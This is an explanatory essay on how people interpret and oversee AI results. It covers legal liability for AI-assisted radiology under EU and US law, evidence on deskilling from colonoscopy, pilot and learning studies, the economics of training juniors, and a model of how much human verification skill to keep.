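Radiologists are mostly under pressure to accept the AI's flags, because few people sue over an extra scan. If a missed bleed brings twenty times as much blame as a needless scan, a radiologist protecting herself will act on any flag with more than about a 5% chance of being right. That is good for patients if a missed bleed is also twenty times as harmful, but if it is only ten times as harmful, she should ignore flags with less than a 9% chance. A radiologist who suspects a bleed that the AI didn't flag has little legal reason to drop her suspicion, because the lack of a flag would protect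 her very little if she dropped it and the bleed was real.

The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied came to reject fewer of the AI's flags. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a third possible reason for this, besides learning and looking less hard.

All of these experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose in court. The differences between groups are more informative, and lawyers negotiating a settlement are likely to consider how similar jurors would react.

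### What to record

According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings on their archived images. A patient's lawyer can show a jury the circle around a cancer that the radiologist passed over. Jurors already find such misses hard to forgive. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as writing that once an abnormality is pointed out and becomes obvious to lay people, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was.

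A hospital could avoid the problem by deleting the flags, but it would lose records that it needs to learn whether the software works and that an injured patient needs to find out what happened. It would do better to have radiologists record their first view and their reasons, as the caseworker did, along with the software version.

The hospital should also keep totals of overruled flags and their outcomes. Suppose radiologists overruled 1,000 flags in a year, and 990 of those patients turned out to be healthy. A lawsuit would be about one of the other ten, and a jury that heard only about that patient might think overruling the AI is reckless. The totals would let the jury see that accepting every flag would have sent 990 healthy people for further tests. The jury could then weigh those tests against finding ten more patients, though whether the tests would have been worth it depends on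 the disease.

Operators should have to give a reason for their decision whether or not they agree with the AI. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report only when they override a system may let a wrong result stand to avoid justifying themselves. Giving a reason takes time in every case. Reading images twice would also take longer, but Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that it should reduce liability when a radiologist misses something.

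### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts its duties on organisations. The *provider* develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer* uses it in its work. A hospital is usually a deployer, and a radiologist it employs is neither. (The Act uses "operator" for providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain, and not for the person at the screen.)

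Four articles of the European Union's AI Act matter most to people who interpret results. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the first and postponed the other three. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the old and new wording.

Article 4 covers all AI systems and already applies. It used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, they only have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said one reason for the change was the burden on smaller companies. The change makes it easier for an employer to comply even if its staff don't understand the system they use.

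Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that reduce it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for police and border control.

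Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for as long as suits its purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months would be far too short for mammograms, because many missed cancers are found only over the next two years.

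These articles cover knowledge and authority fairly well. None of them mentions time, although "support" could include it, and Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources. An insurer could therefore train its claims handler, give her the authority to refuse and still send her 600 decisions a day. A regulator could reasonably object that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed, but the Act doesn't set a limit.

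The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) explains that medical AI has the August 2028 date. Lawmakers did not give it the separate treatment they gave machinery, but that may change. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 proposal that would make the medical-device rules the main framework instead.

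Breaking most of these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The fine doesn't compensate a patient, who has to rely on other laws.

### Scores that make the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, with no meaningful human involvement, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly agreed to by the person. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

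European data protection authorities have said that a company can't avoid this rule just by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produces. They say the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

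This moves responsibility from the person who formally makes the decision to the organisation whose result determines it. It also gives a bank a reason to let its staff interpret scores properly, because it is harder to say that the score decided the case when a loan officer has weighed it against other evidence. The court didn't say how strong the reliance on the score has to be. A high rate of agreement isn't enough to show strong reliance, because a careful loan officer would also agree with a good score most of the time. It would be more informative to check whether the officer ever departs from the score when the file contradicts it.

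The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR in a separate bill, also called the Digital Omnibus. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that member states had delayed a vote on it because they disagreed about its content.

### Liability for defective software

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after that date and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

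Proving that the software was defective and caused harm would be very hard for a patient who has never seen it, so the directive allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce. A doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from others.

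Claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on national law. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that in Romania, for example, a patient has to show harm, fault, and a causal link between the radiologist's work and the harm. The Commission proposed separate rules for negligence claims involving AI but withdrew them in 2025. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that legal doctrine has traditionally put liability on clinicians, and that opaque AI systems make causation and negligence harder to establish. Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to be responsible for a bad outcome from an AI system and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

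### American malpractice law and state rules

In the United States, malpractice is governed mainly by state law. A patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard and caused harm. As Tobia and colleagues explain, courts have traditionally based that standard on what other doctors normally do, while courts in some states now consider what a reasonable doctor would do. Either way, the standard can change as AI spreads. A radiologist who works without AI today is doing what many colleagues do, but if nearly all of them adopt it, she may have to explain why she didn't.

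Patients can also sue the manufacturer, though American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Federal law blocks many claims over devices that passed the strictest federal review. Most AI imaging tools went through a less strict review, so their makers usually don't have this protection.

Some states have added rules about who must decide. Since January 2025, California has required insurers to have a doctor or another qualified health professional, rather than software, make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records that the AI creates. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy. Utah, by contrast, lets AI systems prescribe in its pilot programs.

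The Texas rule makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that this person has time for the review. Green's objection applies, since a clinic could use the doctor's formal duty to justify a system that nobody reviews properly.

### One missed cancer

Suppose a public hospital in an EU country buys a new AI system that scores mammograms. The provider puts the system on the market in January 2027. Two radiologists read each mammogram that gets a high score, and one reads the rest. In April, the provider updates the software. In May, the system gives a 54-year-old woman a low score, and the only radiologist who reads her mammogram passes it as normal. Fourteen months later, the woman finds a lump. Her doctors can now see a faint mass in dense breast tissue on the old image.

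The provider would be responsible for the software. The woman could claim under the new directive, but the missed cancer alone doesn't prove a defect, because every screening system misses some cancers. Suppose that in dense tissue, the system gave a low score to 30% of cancers before the update and 45% after it. The provider would then have to say whether it tested the update on women with dense tissue, why it released the update, and what it told the hospital.

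Even so, the update may have made no difference to this woman. Of every 45 cancers that scored low after the update, 30 would probably have scored low before it too, so there is only about a one in three chance that the old version would have scored hers higher. The provider can check by running the old version on her mammogram, provided somebody kept the image and the old software. If it gives a high score, a second radiologist would have read the image, and the question becomes whether that radiologist would probably have found the mass.

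The hospital would have to answer for how it used the system. Its decision to have one radiologist read the mammograms with low scores may have been reasonable given the evidence from the Swedish trial. But it would also matter whether the hospital tested the system on its own patients, whether anyone noticed the update or compared results before and after it, and how long radiologists had for each image. The woman's lawyer couldn't yet rely on Article 26 of the AI Act, because the high-risk rules for medical devices start in August 2028. Even then, this system would be exempt for a while, unless its design had changed significantly. Her claim would instead rest on national negligence law and the medical-device rules that already apply. In most European countries, the hospital would also have to pay for its employees' negligence.

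The radiologist would have to answer for her reading. To limit hindsight bias, an investigator could mix the image with 99 others from the same period and give ten radiologists the same AI scores and reading time that she had. If eight of them recall the woman, the first radiologist has a lot to explain. If only two do, she was probably not careless. The hospital could then repeat the exercise with more time or without the scores. If eight radiologists then recall the woman, the hospital's arrangements are more to blame than its radiologist.

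She would also have to show that she formed her own view. If she recorded that she saw the density, compared it with an older image and judged it unchanged, people can discuss whether that was reasonable. If she wrote only "normal, low AI score", she may have relied on the software for a judgment she was there to make. If she had noticed the system missing masses in dense tissue before, she should have reported it.

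If the system marked the mass and the radiologist dismissed the mark, a jury would probably judge the radiologist more harshly than if there had been no AI. The provider is much less responsible than if the system had missed the mass, unless the software marked so many harmless spots that radiologists had good reason to disregard it. In that case, the hospital would also have to explain why it kept using the tool.

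More than one of the three may be at fault, or none of them may be. The mass may have been too faint for a sound system and a careful reader to detect, even in a well-organised hospital. The woman would then have no negligence claim and probably no product claim either. Some countries compensate patients without requiring proof of negligence. Sweden's patient insurance, for instance, covers many injuries that an experienced specialist could have avoided.

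## Skills that fade and skills never learned

An investigator who asks whether a radiologist formed her own view of a mammogram assumes she was still able to. If she has spent five years reading mammograms with a software score next to them, she may have become worse at reading one without it. A younger colleague who trained with the software may never have learned to do so. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

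*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* takes three terms for such problems from Berzin and Topol. *Deskilling* is losing an ability. *Never-skilling* is failing to develop an ability because the AI does the work one would have learned it from. *Mis-skilling* is learning the AI's errors as if they were correct.

Lost skills, skills never learned and mis-skilling each require a different test. To find out whether a radiologist who worked before the software arrived has lost skill, a researcher would compare her unaided reading now with her unaided reading then. A younger radiologist who has always worked with the software has no earlier record to compare, so the researcher would compare him with people who trained without it. To detect mis-skilling, the researcher would look for the software's characteristic mistakes in work that people do without it.

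### Why doing the task helps in interpreting it

Someone who can do a task can compare the AI's answer with her own. She also knows what cases usually look like and has made many of the common mistakes herself. This kind of experience let the caseworker discount the calls from a relative in a custody dispute, and may have helped Allegheny County's screeners resist wrong scores.

But interpreting doesn't require every part of the old skill. An engineer who reviews AI-written code has to understand what the code does and find its faults, but she rarely needs to remember the exact syntax of a command.

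With enough feedback, a person can learn when to trust a system without being able to do its task. The grid controller, who soon sees the true demand, may learn that the forecast is usually too low on the first cold night of autumn, even if she could not produce a forecast herself. Unaided skill therefore matters most where people learn the outcome late or never. A doctor using a five-year cancer risk score, for example, gets almost no such feedback, so she has to rely much more on what she knows about cancer.

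### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others.

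The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before it arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, on days when the tool was off. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

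A fall of this size among such experienced doctors is worrying, but AI was not the only change. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier, and the new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

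The examinations with AI raise the same doubt. Endoscopists using AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, more than they found without it in the same months but less than they had found before they had any AI. Both rates would have fallen like this if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The figures also fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues suggest, which is that AI made the doctors worse when they worked without it. They add that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of such tools by comparing them with doctors whose skills had weakened in the same way.

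The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have been about 26.4%. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more. Part of the explanation may be *regression to the mean*: people with unusually high results in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, because luck contributed to the first. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres, because the rates fell most at those that started highest.

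Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of practice are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused without the AI, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when a detection tool was on. A hospital would need to retrain doctors who had forgotten how to look, but not those who had only stopped looking as hard.

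In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a third possibility, which they call *skill reallocation*. Doctors may focus less on spotting growths because the AI does that reliably, and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study can't show whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating". Sánchez (2026) similarly concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

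### A Norwegian test with a different result

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

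| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced endoscopists showed no detectable change. The less experienced ones found more polyps with AI, but they kept almost none of that gain in the last phase once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for who did each examination. The group's unadjusted average stayed somewhat higher because those with low detection rates did few examinations in that phase. The AI apparently helped the less experienced doctors while it was on without teaching them much.

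This doesn't refute the Polish study. The Norwegian endoscopists worked without AI after the trial had taken it away, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may therefore be temporary, which would fit the idea that the Polish doctors were making less effort. The Norwegian study also ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss. Its result for experienced endoscopists is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

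Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years and improved faster among doctors who were already good at it. However, doctors may improve over three years for many other reasons. These studies suggest that rapid and permanent deskilling among endoscopists is unlikely, but they don't settle whether doctors who use AI on most days do worse on the days they work without it.

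### What pilots and accountants forgot

Aviation psychologists were studying how skills fade long before clinics used AI. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly.

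*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying. Sixteen airline pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

The pilots flew by hand fairly well. Without the autopilot and flight director (which tells a pilot what control inputs to make), they missed 15% of their assigned speeds on the arrival, compared with 8% on full automation, and they hardly ever left their course. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point on the route. They had all learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb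 away from the runway without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator failed, 15 noticed and nine identified the problem. In the hardest test, every airspeed reading was false, and 15 pilots slowed down until a stall warning went off. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after at most two stall warnings, but the others had between four and 13.

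The pilots were good at noticing that a number looked odd but much worse at working out what it meant, which is the skill that interpreting requires. Practice isn't the only possible remedy. The pilots who navigated worst were also those whose thoughts wandered most during the flights, and Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep these skills better than those who stop paying attention once it is set. But wandering thoughts could also have caused the errors directly, with no loss of skill. The experiment didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

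Most office workers never have to show what they can do without their software. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT services company where some did. For over a decade, a program had handled the company's accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, including how much value each lost every year. In 2015, managers replaced it with a general accounting system, and staff had to do much of this work by hand, typically in a spreadsheet.

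The accountants found they had lost some of the expertise the work required. They were unsure of procedures and thought they were likely to make mistakes, and a wrong tax report can bring legal penalties. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call such deskilling *latent* because nobody could see it while the program was running, so the managers who withdrew the program would have had no reason to expect trouble.

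This small case study draws on 18 interviews. In the first round of 13, only three people mentioned the old program, and two of them worked directly on fixed assets. Because the interviews took place after the change, they also can't separate what people forgot from what was new or simply tedious. The program followed fixed rules rather than using AI, so an accountant could in principle have recalculated its results. An operator who has to interpret an AI's result could lose the same kind of knowledge and have no calculation to fall back on.

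### Learning with the answer at hand

The pilots and accountants had once been able to do the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something for the first time. They asked 52 software engineers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for handling several tasks at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

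The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could be due to chance. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill an engineer needs most when reviewing an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors while writing their programs and having to fix them alone.

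Watching recordings of the participants' screens, Shen and Tamkin found six ways of using the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from the AI, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
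| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people with no AI. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. The whole exercise took about an hour and the quiz followed at once, so the study can't show whether the difference would last, or whether an engineer who uses Trio every day would catch up within a week.

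A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues is better evidence that the way people use AI matters, because the researchers decided which students used which kind. Tsipursky (2026) recounts in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a tutor designed to make them work through the problem, or no AI. During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, and the tutor group did about as well as those students.

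Practice scores therefore did not show how much students had learned. The tutor avoided the harm, but there was no clear evidence that it taught students more than ordinary practice did. Both versions used GPT-4, so a newer tutor could do better. But a newer chatbot would make fewer mistakes, giving students even less reason to work out answers themselves.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together several other experiments. In one by Barcaui, 120 people studied with or without unrestricted use of a chatbot, and the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

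Making help slightly harder to get may reduce the harm, though the evidence is weak. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles. From the first phase to the last, both without AI help, participants' average reward rose by 1.95 in the group that never had AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help, and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The gains would fall in this order if help displaced learning, but even the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups could be due to chance.

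### Learning the AI's mistakes

There is much less evidence of mis-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites as examples cases where clinicians abandon a correct judgement after wrong advice from an AI. These cases show automation bias, but the effect may be limited to that one decision. To show mis-skilling, an experiment would have to remove the AI and find that people kept making its mistakes.

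A trainee could easily learn a model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. If a trainee worked with such a model for a year and rarely found out what her patients really had, she might come to see old age itself as a sign of pneumonia. If she later judged cases before seeing the model's result, the two would often agree, and she would take this as confirmation. Unlike an experienced doctor, she would have no patients from before the model arrived to compare with.

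Feedback should protect against this. If tests regularly showed that her older patients had heart failure instead, she might notice the pattern. Mis-skilling is therefore most likely when operators have to interpret results and rarely find out what was correct.

### People who kept what they learned

Other studies have found that people learn from AI and keep what they learn. The best-known workplace example is a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents at one company. An AI system suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. According to Tsipursky, agents with access to it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

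During system outages, agents who had been using the AI kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones. This suggests that they had learned from the AI's advice and weren't merely copying it. The outages show people doing their real job without the AI, which few other studies have managed, but they aren't a proper test of lasting skill.

Not all workplace gains last like this. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI let consultants without technical training do data-science tasks. The consultants could no longer do these tasks once they lost access to the AI, which the researchers compared to an exoskeleton.

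Students can also keep what they learn. In a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test. When the researchers excluded them, the advantage was between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how they identified the rule-breakers. Fan reports that students who had used the AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it.

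Trainee surgeons also learned from AI. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees used a surgical robot to practise stitching a kidney outside the body while an AI system showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still did better than a comparison group when they stitched without the guidance.

In many of these cases, people who kept their skill still did the difficult part themselves. The surgeons did the stitching, and support agents had to choose a reply, see how the customer reacted and deal with the next problem. Students who copied a solution did none of the work that the exam would test. Fan considers this explanation strong but not yet established, because experiments have assigned people different tools without controlling how much of the thinking they did. Support work also differs from maths in that a good reply is easy to imitate.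 Someone can learn a polite opening by seeing it fifty times, but she can't learn to find a bug or a tumour just by seeing the answer.

### Who pays for a trainee

A junior who wants to do the difficult part herself still needs an employer who will let her. Training takes senior people's time, and a trainee who has learned the job can leave for another firm. Many employers have therefore recovered the cost during training by giving trainees routine work worth more than their pay. If AI does that work more cheaply, employers may stop training juniors this way, even though the training is as valuable as ever.

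Suppose an accounting firm takes on a trainee for two years. The figures below are invented and show one year.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the trainee's routine work | $85,000 | $20,000 |
| Trainee's pay | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Senior staff's time for training | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Firm's gain or loss | +$5,000 | −$60,000 |

The trainee does the same work as before, but the firm can now get it from an AI system for $20,000, so her work is worth only that much. The firm would lose $120,000 on her over two years. It can't solve this by cutting her pay, since it would lose $10,000 a year even if she worked for nothing.

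The training could still be well worth having. If a qualified accountant earns $25,000 a year more because of it, she gains $500,000 over 20 years, about four times what the training costs the firm. But few trainees could afford to pay for it in advance. The firm won't pay either if other firms can hire her as soon as she qualifies, since each firm would rather employ experts trained elsewhere.

Economists have begun to model this problem. Fan cites work by Ide and by Garicano and Rayo in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors acquire *tacit skill*, know-how that people learn by working and can't easily put into words. Much of the skill an operator needs to interpret AI results is tacit, such as knowing which entries in a file tend to be unreliable.

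The damage would take years to appear. Suppose people in a profession work for 20 years after they qualify, and the number who qualify each year falls by half. After five years, the profession has lost only an eighth of its experts, so a firm could easily conclude that it was managing well with fewer trainees. When it noticed a shortage, it would need years to train replacements and would have fewer experts to train them.

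The collapse isn't inevitable, because AI may also make trainees more useful and easier to teach. If the accounting trainee could use AI to do work worth $65,000 that the AI can't do alone, and if it answered enough of her questions to cut the cost of senior staff's time to $10,000, the firm would again gain $5,000 a year. AI could also make experts more valuable, giving trainees a reason to accept lower pay at the start. Which effect is larger probably differs between professions. But a trainee who is profitable because she passes on the AI's work quickly may be learning very little, as the coding experiment suggests.

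### What the hiring figures can show

If employers are responding this way, junior hiring should be falling. Fan cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) as early evidence that it has fallen at firms that adopted AI.

Estimates of how much AI contributed to such a fall in junior hiring depend on which firms are compared. In an invented example, firms that adopted AI cut junior hiring by 20% and other firms cut it by 12%. Something that affected every employer, such as higher interest rates, may explain the 12%, leaving eight percentage points that AI might have caused. Even those eight are doubtful if the adopters were mostly software companies that had hired too many people a few years earlier. The comparison could also understate AI's effect if firms without AI stopped hiring juniors because they expected to adopt it soon.

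Comparing jobs within the same firm would be more convincing. If a company hires fewer junior programmers but as many junior salespeople and senior programmers as before, a general shortage of money is a poor explanation. Timing matters too, because a decline that began before AI could do the work must have started for another reason.

The Danish payroll study by Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours. This doesn't rule out a fall in hiring, because people a firm never hired don't appear in its payroll, and existing workers' pay and hours could stay the same while the firm hired fewer new ones.

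The evidence suggests that AI may be reducing junior hiring at some firms, but it is too weak to establish how many jobs this involves or whether the reason is the one in the apprenticeship models. A firm might also hire fewer juniors because it spent the money on AI systems, or because its managers overestimated what those systems could do. In either case, it could start hiring again without a new way to pay for training.

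Hiring figures also don't measure what juniors learn on the job. Fan points out that AI companies' data on millions of conversations shows what people use AI for, but not what they can do without it. A firm could hire as many juniors as ever and have them all work like the four engineers who left the coding to the AI. Its hiring and output would look healthy, and it would discover what the juniors hadn't learned only when one of them had to explain why the AI's code was wrong.

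## How much unaided skill to keep

A company can keep too much unaided skill as well as too little, because keeping people able to work without an AI system costs money. Engineers review software changes more slowly when they practise without their usual analysis tool, and the company gets little in return if the tool never fails.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how much unaided skill a company will keep and how much it needs. In their model, staff look for errors of a specified kind, such as bugs in changes to an important program, with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Doctors and caseworkers who interpret AI results have a broader task, so only part of the model applies to them.

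### What an extra unit of skill is worth

Gan and Gan measure detection with the *sensitivity index*, d′ (read "d prime"), which measures how well someone separates faulty from sound cases:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of faulty cases she rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases she rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who rejects 50% of faulty cases and 5% of sound cases has a d′ of z(50%) − z(5%) = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645.

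A measure of skill has to include false alarms, because someone who rejected every change would detect every error. A reviewer who detects 79% of errors but rejects 20% of sound changes also has a d′ of 1.645. She is more willing to reject changes but no better at telling faulty changes from sound ones.

When sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up. The reviewer's d′ is 1.645, which gives a square of 2.71. In the model, 0.25 of this comes from what anyone could see without special training, and the other 2.46 comes from skill. A checker with a d′ of 2.5 adds 6.25, for a total of 8.96 and a combined d′ of 2.99. With the checker, the reviewer detects 91% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

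The table uses the same formula to show what one more unit of skill would add with different checkers.

| Checker | Errors detected per 1,000 | Extra errors detected with one more unit of skill |
|---|---|---|
| None, or not working | 500 | 110 |
| Weak (adds 2.25) | 719 | 67 |
| Middling (adds 6.25) | 911 | 23 |
| Strong (adds 16) | 996 | 1 |

If the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, an operator with one extra unit of skill detects about 76 more errors per 1,000 with the weak checker (0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 67) and about 23 more with the strong one. Training that was worth its cost with the weak checker may no longer be worth it once the company buys the strong one.

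Gan and Gan prove that a better checker always has this effect if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Below that rate, the opposite can happen when people and the checker together detect fewer than half of the errors, because a little more evidence then makes a large difference.

### Three simulated organisations

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations over time that differ only in their checkers. Each loses 15% of its skill every period and decides how much practice and training to pay for. Each also bears the full harm from the errors it misses, so none can save money by letting that harm fall on others. The checkers are unavailable 20% of the time, in outages that average about eight periods.

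| | Weak checker | Middling checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
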